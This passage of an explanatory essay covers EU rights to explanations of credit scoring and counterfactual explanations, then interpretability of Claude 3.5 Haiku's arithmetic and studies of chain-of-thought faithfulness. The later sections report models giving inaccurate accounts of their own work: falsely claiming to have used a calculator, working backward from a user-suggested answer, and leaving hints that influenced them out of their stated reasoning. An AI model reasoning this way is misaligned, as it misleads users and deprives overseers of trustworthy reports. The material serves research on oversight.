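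The court also required the explanation to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough (paragraph 59). The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used (paragraph 61). The complexity of the calculation is no excuse for failing to explain it (paragraph 61), so a bank cannot defend itself by saying that nobody understands its neural network.

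It may be hard to meet both requirements. A faithful account of a complex model can be unreadable, and shortening it can leave out whatever decided the outcome. The judges did not say how to resolve this. The simplest solution for a scoring company may be Rudin's, which is to calculate the score from a short table of points, so that a one-page explanation can be both faithful and readable.

The judges did not address each item on the expert's list. They noted that people can already check their recorded data under another part of Article 15 (paragraph 63). On the formula, they cited official guidance that organisations do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. CK may therefore receive an explanation she can understand but cannot check by recalculating the score.

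Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would compromise a company's trade secret, but the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion (paragraph 75). A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see (paragraph 76). The Wisconsin justices approved the use of COMPAS without learning how it worked, whereas under the EU ruling an independent body can compare the explanation with the real calculation, even if the person affected cannot.

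This protection depends on a judge or official with the expertise to make the comparison, and on a person willing to pursue the matter. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK's first court victory, and it still left the judge in Vienna to decide what CK would receive.

### The suggestion in paragraph 62

The judges suggested that, for an assessment like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced to this debate in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Two of the three had just argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. In this paper, they and their co-author proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could give anyway, to help people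 understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

A counterfactual explanation describes a case as similar as possible to the person's own that would have led to a different decision. To find one, software looks for the altered record x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

In this formula, x is the person's real record, x′ is the altered record, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered record, and y′ is the score the person needed. The first part grows as f(x′) gets further from y′, and λ sets how much that counts. The second part, d, measures how far the altered record is from the real one. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each variable by how far people typically are from its median, so that euros and years become comparable. The software needs only the model's outputs, so the company can keep its formula secret.

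Suppose a company calculates a credit score as

20 + monthly income in hundreds of euros + 4 × years at current address − 10 × late payments in the past year,

and phone operators accept anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has lived at the same address for three years and has one late payment on record. The score is 20 + 20 + 12 − 10 = 42, so the operator refuses. Any one of three changes would have reversed the decision. The distances in the table assume that people typically differ from the middle value by four years at their address, one late payment and 400 euros of income.

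| Change to the record | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five years at the address instead of three | 50 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |
| No late payment | 52 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| 2,800 euros a month instead of 2,000 | 50 | 800 / 400 = 2 |

The software would select the first change, and the applicant would learn that two more years at the same address would have been enough. If people's time at their address typically differed by only one year in the data, the distance for that change would rise to 2, and the software would select the late payment instead, though both explanations are true of the same model.

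Either explanation may satisfy an applicant who only wants a phone contract. But if the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant needs to be told about it, because an explanation about the address would not reveal the mistake.

### Which mistakes an explanation can expose

After receiving a counterfactual explanation, this applicant can either accept the decision and try to get a better one in future, which researchers call recourse, or contest the decision as wrong. Most technical research on counterfactuals has concerned recourse. Two papers from 2026 examine whether counterfactuals also help people contest decisions.

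Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful against discrimination. If a company rejected a job applicant but would have interviewed him if he were white and otherwise the same, he has good grounds to demand a review. The counterfactual does not have to describe the smallest possible change, because he is entitled to object to his ethnicity making any difference.

Getting the company to reveal that statement is difficult. Software for recourse looks for things people can change, such as income, and not for age or ethnicity. Dun & Bradstreet's data on CK included her date of birth and sex, and a tool set to offer practical advice would never mention either. Testing one protected characteristic at a time may also miss the problem. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Two characteristics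 give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

A company also has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself. It can choose among many true counterfactuals and send one that makes the decision look reasonable. Philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking".

Someone contesting a decision may need other evidence besides a correct counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled service jobs by employers that used personality tests. His rejection led to a discrimination lawsuit. Knowing that a better test result would have led to an interview would have helped him, but he would still have had to show that his disorder explained the result and that it did not affect his work.

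In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) reach the harsher conclusion that counterfactuals, LIME and the if-then rules called anchors can reveal that a model makes mistakes near an applicant's case, but cannot show that the applicant's own refusal was one of them. They judge refusals by the lender's own standard, which is to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying, given their data, exceeds some threshold. A refusal is wrong if the applicant's real chance is above that threshold.

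Their clearest example comes from a decision tree they trained on German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more does not make someone a safer borrower, so something is wrong with the model. But the applicant cannot tell whether the model was wrong to refuse 1,344 marks or would have been wrong to approve 1,382.

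An invented example shows that the refusal can be correct. Suppose x is an applicant's real chance of repaying, and the bank lends if it estimates that chance at more than 0.5. When x is below 0.5, the bank's faulty model estimates 2x. An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. The counterfactual is an almost identical applicant with x = 0.26, whose estimate of 0.52 is high enough for a loan. The explanation exposes a real mistake, which is the loan to the second applicant.

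LIME gives even weaker evidence. For the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks, it also showed that requesting a larger loan raised the chance of approval. An odd result like this can prove that the model's estimates are wrong for some similar applicants, but its decisions about them may all still be right, since an estimate of 0.8 and a real chance of 0.6 both lead to a loan.

Anchors can show that the model makes at least one wrong decision among similar cases. In the German records, one anchor combined the state of an applicant's checking account with a loan lasting more than 31 months. The model refused all 83 people in the training data who met both conditions. Under the researchers' assumption, ten of them had enough savings that they should have got the loan. The applicant whose refusal the anchor explained was in fact a good credit risk, but the anchor was not enough to prove it.

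The two papers disagree less than they seem to because they set different standards. Huang and Grote ask whether there is enough evidence to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether there is enough to overturn the decision. The 38 marks should persuade any honest lender to review its decision, but they do not prove that it should grant the loan. Both papers rely mainly on definitions, proofs and constructed examples, so they show what people could infer from an explanation but do not measure how often real complaints succeed.

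### What would help more

The best remedy for wrong data is to show people their records. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt for a mortgage applicant, she will notice the mistake at once when she sees the entry, but a counterfactual will reveal it only if it concerns her debt. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people run the model again with corrected data. If the correction turns a refusal into an approval, the lender can hardly object without casting doubt on its own model.

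People should also be able to submit facts that the model did not use. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that leaves him with too much iron, so the model may be wrong about him even if it is accurate for most vegans. A counterfactual about his diet would help him see why, but only if he knew enough about iron, fatigue and his disorder to make the connection.

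Training many models provides another, less obvious kind of evidence. Random choices during training can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse. Either the 30 or the 70 must be wrong about what the applicant's data justify, so at least 30 models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this disagreement and regard it as a ground for contesting the decision. The disagreement shows that the outcome depended partly on chance, but not that the bank's own model was wrong, so it is a better reason to have a human review the case than to reverse the decision automatically.

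Huang and Grote propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves by asking the model a limited number of "what if" questions. Someone with CK's data could ask what would happen if she were a man or ten years older. Case workers would help people decide what to ask, since most applicants do not know which facts matter legally.

The limit on questions protects the company and other people's privacy, but it makes the search less likely to succeed. The invented credit formula above has a starting value and three weights. Anyone who knew its form could work out all four numbers from the scores for four well-chosen records. If the company returned only "accepted" or "refused", copying the formula would take many more questions, but the applicant would also learn less from each answer.

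Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. Their argument is strong for recorded data, which Article 15 covers, and for new facts, since Article 22 lets people express their point of view. A right to put questions to a model is more doubtful, though paragraph 62 of the CK ruling offers some support for it. The ruling does not require a lender to train a hundred models.

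### Two newer rights

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. A lender may avoid the duty to explain by having an employee make a real decision with the score as one consideration. Two newer EU laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision seriously affects the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether an applicant can repay, Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets the applicant ask for a human to intervene, explain the assessment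 and review it.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the decision be fully automated? | Yes, but a score can count as the decision | No | No |
| Who must explain? | Whoever controls the processing, including a scoring company | The organisation that uses the AI system and takes the decision | The lender |
| What must they explain? | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
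| Does the same law give a right to contest or review? | Yes, to contest | Not in this article | Yes, to request a review |
| Applies from | May 2018 | August 2026, with a large exception | 20 November 2026, through national laws |

The exception to Article 86 arose when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable. The regulation postponed the main high-risk rules for credit scoring and similar uses to 2 December 2027, but kept Article 86's original date of 2 August 2026. Under a transitional rule, however, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means people cannot yet use Article 86 against an existing credit-scoring system, and may never be able to if the company does not significantly change its design. A court could read the dates differently.

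Neither law would clearly have helped CK. The Consumer Credit Directive does not normally cover a phone service that the customer pays for monthly. Article 86 is written for cases where the organisation using the AI system also makes the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet ran the system and the phone operator refused the contract. The SCHUFA ruling closed a similar gap under the GDPR. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so the CK ruling may have narrowed its role in fully automated decisions.

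### A ranking of methods for Article 86

A company complying with Article 86 must choose a method for producing its explanations. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked ten such methods. They rated each from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability (similar cases get similar explanations). They took first estimates from ChatGPT, then reviewed the research and changed every estimate. A legal expert among them judged which properties Article 86 requires.

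For Article 86, the overall score is the average of three marks between 0 and 1, for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP scores 1 for faithfulness and 0.6 for brevity. Its robustness mark is a weighted average of stability and resistance to manipulation. Resistance to manipulation counts half as much because the researchers think the law requires it only in part: (0.8 + ½ × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8. SHAP's overall score is therefore 0.80. The table applies the same formula to five of the methods. RuleSHAP uses SHAP to select if-then rules, and DiCE generates counterfactuals.

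| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof that a company complies with the law. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2. But they did not vary their own ratings, which matter more. If they had given SHAP the same stability rating as DiCE, 1 instead of 4, its overall score would have fallen to 0.67, the same as DiCE's.

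SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is also hard to reconcile with the proof by Günther and colleagues that exact SHAP values can be uninformative about a complex model. SHAP values do not provide the information that the judges suggested for CK, either. The ranking does not measure whether people understood an explanation or managed to contest a decision with it.

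## How a language model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an account of how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in school, including carrying the one.

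LIME and SHAP could not have revealed this mismatch, because they use only a model's inputs and outputs, which are the same for both ways of adding. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the computation itself, and they can test their findings by steering. They add or remove a pattern in the activations, the lists of numbers the network computes as it runs, and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

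### Why single neurons mislead

The research began with networks that recognise images. In a series of articles that started in 2020, researchers looked for circuits, groups of connected units that together do a recognisable job. Some of the units, or neurons, were easy to interpret, such as those in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. From 2021, researchers at Anthropic extended the approach to language models, starting with very small ones.

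Neurons in language models are harder to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and that many respond to unrelated things. Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars. A researcher who has seen it respond only to texts about cats might label it "cat", then be surprised that switching it off also changes what the model writes about cars.

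Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name. Each feature is a direction, like an arrow, and the network adds up the arrows of all the features present.

The smallest interesting case has three features and only two numbers to store them in. The three arrows have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

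A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

The network reads how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activations by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adding the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Reading A correctly gives 1. Reading B gives 1 × (−½) + 0 × √3/2 = −½, although B is absent, and reading C also gives −½. These errors are called interference. A unit that turns negative sums into zero removes them, so the network detects only A.

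The arrangement fails when several features are present at once. With A and B together, reading either gives ½ instead of 1. With all three, the arrows cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no features are present. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. The example also shows why single neurons are misleading. The first of the two numbers is 1 for A and −½ for B or C, so it responds to all three features and doesn't represent any one of them.

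Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In other small networks, they found triangles like the one above.

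A large language model has thousands of numbers at each point instead of two. The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so such a model can store very many features with interference well below one half. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of their result applies to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that picturing each feature as one arrow is incomplete, because some quantities in language models lie along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

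### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features are directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train to do this. It rewrites the activations x as a much longer list f, in which each entry is the strength of one feature and almost all entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. A typical version is

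- encoder: f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)
- decoder: x̂ = W₂f + b₂
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f).

The SAE learns the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The columns of W₂ are the feature directions. The first part of the loss measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second part penalises it for using many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

The three arrows show why the penalty is necessary. An SAE can describe the activations (1, 0) as "A at strength 1" or as "A at strength 2, B at 1 and C at 1", because one each of A, B and C cancel out. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. Training therefore favours the first, which is also the one a person would find useful.

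*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this method to small language models. Anthropic's researchers then used it on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). A person has to name each feature an SAE finds by reading the texts in which it is strong and deciding what they have in common. Google DeepMind's researchers later questioned how useful the results are in practice.

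### From features to a circuit

SAE features show what a network represents at one point, but not how it gets from one feature to the next. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To trace how it gets from feature to feature, researchers have to account for two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Between the attention layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose neurons process the information at each token separately.

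A transcoder is a variant of the SAE that imitates an MLP layer. An SAE receives activations and rebuilds the same activations, while a transcoder receives what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out:

loss: ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f).

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this method to trace circuits. A transcoder does the same job as the MLP, so researchers can replace the MLP with it and follow how one feature affects another.

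*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the addition study. The method lets each feature contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, which shortens the chains a person has to follow. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features in successive steps that all meant "Copenhagen", and the cross-layer version merged them.

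Ameisen and colleagues then built a replacement model, a copy of the language model with transcoder features instead of MLP neurons. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time. The test excluded easy cases, where the original's confidence was above 80%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. Its reconstruction error was still about 22%.

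Because the copy is wrong half the time, the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add the difference between the copy and the original as "error nodes", and fix the attention layers' behaviour at what it was on that prompt. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may reach that output differently.

From the corrected copy, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The arrow from node s to node t has the value

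A(s → t) = strength of s × weight from s to t.

If a feature has strength 2 and the weight to the next feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The contributions into a feature add up to its total input, much as SHAP values add up to a score. SHAP assigns contributions only to a model's inputs, while an attribution graph also assigns them to the steps in between. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Software removes the least important parts, and a researcher groups the remaining features by hand and labels the groups.

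Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because the prompt doesn't mention California.

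### Two paths to 95

The addition study used the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature did, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when the feature was active. A feature that responds whenever the second number ends in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes. The model reaches the answer by two main paths.

| | Size of the sum | Last digit |
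|---|---|---|
| Features for the numbers | One near 36, one near 60 | One ends in 6, one ends in 9 |
| Features for the combination | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Features for the result | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The labels on the left are approximate, so they don't quite add up. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate only has to be accurate enough to determine the tens digit. The model also uses a path of medium precision, which the researchers leave out of their simplest account.

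The features for combinations work like a memorised table of one-digit sums. The network needs something like them because a single feature only adds up one contribution from each number and responds if the total is positive. Suppose a feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because they make 5. The same four contributions also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must be positive too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore can't recognise every way of making 5 in a single step, and the table entries provide the step in between.

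In steering experiments, the researchers then suppressed the features for "ends in 6". This weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

The answer of 98 is not conclusive evidence of two paths, because someone who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98 by the school method. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The better evidence for two paths is that each kept working when the other was disturbed. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carried one, so disturbing the ones digit should also disturb the tens digit.

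The same features are also active in text that doesn't ask for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. These results make it less likely that the circuit is specific to one prompt.

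Other researchers have also described language models doing arithmetic by methods other than the one taught in school, though the details differ between studies. Nikankin and colleagues, whose plots Ameisen and colleagues borrowed, had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together favour the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several studies in which models seem to combine information about the remainders left by several divisors, such as the last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10.

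### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in one word, then asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the computation for this conversation and found the same features as for the sum alone.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many human explanations of arithmetic in its training data. Training also adjusted the model's weights until its sums were right, but nobody showed it a method for adding. It therefore had no description of its own circuit to repeat.

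Whether the reply is a bad explanation depends on who needs it. It correctly describes the school method, which a pupil can use to check that 95 is right, so it is a good justification of the answer in Müller's sense. A developer who relied on it to predict what happens inside the network would be wrong, because it leaves out the rough estimate that the network makes without carrying the one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model from October 2024, and newer models may describe themselves better. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If this is right, a model could accurately describe some of its steps but have no access to others, and the steps of simple addition may well be among those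 it can't access.

### What the researchers could not explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are all successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model computes. Understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even on prompts of tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

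The graphs' largest gap is in explaining attention, since they show what information moves between tokens but not why. In one test, the researchers asked the model what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the model's answer, B, to a feature that marks text following the letter B, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

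Errors in the replacement model can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to see. The researchers used scrambled spelling to ask the language model for a program to search for passwords, and it refused. Almost all the nodes in the graph for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks it a question, and other features switch them off when the question is about someone famous. To explain why the model invents an answer about an obscure person, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph shows only active features.

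A missing feature is also hard to interpret. In a study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model often chose a rhyme before it began the line, but they found features for the planned word in only about half the poems. In the other half, the model might not have planned ahead, or the transcoder might have lacked the right features.

Features can also be mislabeled. The researchers at first took the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature for a general "ends in 5" feature, because they had judged it from ordinary text. They noticed the mistake when they plotted all 10,000 sums. There is no such complete set of test cases for features related to refusing a request or flattering a user, so similar mistakes could easily go unnoticed.

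A graph can look correct and still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The results agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. When they disturbed the corrected copy and the original model in the same way, the two behaved similarly one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore most reliable for short steps that the researchers have tested by steering.

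These gaps matter more to overseers than to curious scientists. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no dangerous reasoning in a model would be only weak evidence that the model is safe, because they could easily have missed some.

### What later work improved

Researchers have since worked on several of these problems. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers described in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, how to trace attention back to pairs of features, one at the token that receives the information and one at the token that supplies it. This let them confirm some guesses from the March study that they had been unable to test. They still list many open questions about attention.

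Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that lets people outside the company draw attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Anyone can explore such graphs on the website Neuronpedia, which added attention mechanisms in 2026. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire confirmed that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with little guidance, but saw signs that they may break a computation down differently from the model itself.

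A February 2026 post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, has added to that doubt by arguing that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for learning unfaithful circuits. In the Copenhagen example, merging seven steps into one makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model goes through all seven, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged this risk.

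Efforts to reduce the human labour involved have had mixed results. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes software that groups related features so that people have less labelling to do. But in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that also process images, human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. Anthropic's researchers have tried a more direct approach by training Claude to translate its activations into ordinary language.

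A feature can be clearly present in a model and still have no visible effect on behaviour when someone steers it. In a short note in *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help to predict whether steering it will change what the model does. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

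### Reasoning that users can read

Few people will ever look at an attribution graph. Most users see the model's stated reasoning, the text it writes before or alongside its answer. In the addition example, the explanation came after the answer and could not have influenced it. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because a language model takes its own earlier text into account as it writes. The text can then be part of the computation, as notes on paper are for a person doing long division. But the model may also have settled on an answer before writing the reasoning, in which case the reasoning plays no part in producing it.

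Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku described its work accurately on one problem and inaccurately on another. To find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did. On a harder problem, multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation.

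The researchers then told the model that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which could pass for honest rounding of the true value, about 0.755. The graph showed, however, that the model got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning led to those instead. Someone who read only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation that happened to match the suggested answer.

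Tracing every answer in this way is impractical, so most researchers test stated reasoning from outside. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Put a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may not be using that step.
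- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, something other than the meaning was affecting it.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the content of the reasoning did not matter.

These tests show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether the text leaves something out. To find omissions, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that an expert prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 20%.

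In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran this experiment on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models rarely disclosed the hints that had changed their answers, although one might expect this training to make their text more honest. They disclosed the hints as little as 1% of the time and often no more than 20%, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

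Other researchers have found very different rates. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights, to a DeepSeek model that had not had this training. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles.

| Researchers | Model | What influenced the model | Disclosed |
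|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek, without reasoning training | Cues in exam questions | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | Cues in exam questions | 59% |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek-R1 | Harmful hints in puzzles | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek-R1 | Helpful hints in puzzles | Under 2% |

The first two rows suggest that training a model to reason makes it much more open about what influences it. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, make models less open. But the last two rows show that DeepSeek-R1's openness depended on how the hint affected its answer. It nearly always mentioned a hint that would have harmed its answer and almost never mentioned one that helped. A person might do the same, since people tend to remark on bad advice but often use good advice without mentioning it.

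Hint experiments are artificial, and some answers change by chance, so a few of the "undisclosed" hints may have had no influence. But the problem also appears without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on questions with nothing added and looked for contradictions in their answers. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. If it gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments cannot be the real reason for an accurate judgement. Reasoning models did better than others on this test but were not entirely faithful.

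The order of the answer options can also influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which reordering the options lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order and gave reasons for whichever answer they had chosen. Omissions like this were the errors that readers noticed least often in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

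### The newest measurements

Measurements from 2026 cover many more models, but they have not produced an agreed figure. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that Young tested 12 models with public weights and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. The paper's own experiments, on 16 leading models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, had similar results. They measured whether the written steps are necessary for the answer and whether they are sufficient, which requires only ordinary access to a model.

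Studies report different rates partly because they measure faithfulness differently. Researchers usually use another program to decide whether a passage such as "the note also suggests B" counts as disclosing the hint, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how sensitive the results are to that program. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), faithfulness also depended on where and how the researchers delivered the cue. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and an overseer can learn little from a developer's single percentage without the details of the test.

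Users may not see the text that researchers score. Reasoning models often write long private notes and then a short answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that the notes and the answer can differ in how faithful they are. If a model mentions a hint only in its notes, someone who reads only the answer won't see it.

There is a good argument that stated reasoning is still worth reading. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its explanation could be wrong without affecting the answer. But if a model can solve a problem only by writing out hundreds of steps, the text has to contain much of the real computation, and leaving out an important part would make the answer wrong. On this view, the text is least reliable for easy questions and most reliable for long, difficult tasks, where mistakes or misconduct could do more harm. The argument weakens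 as models become able to do more without writing, and it doesn't cover influences such as a hint, which a model can follow without any extra steps.

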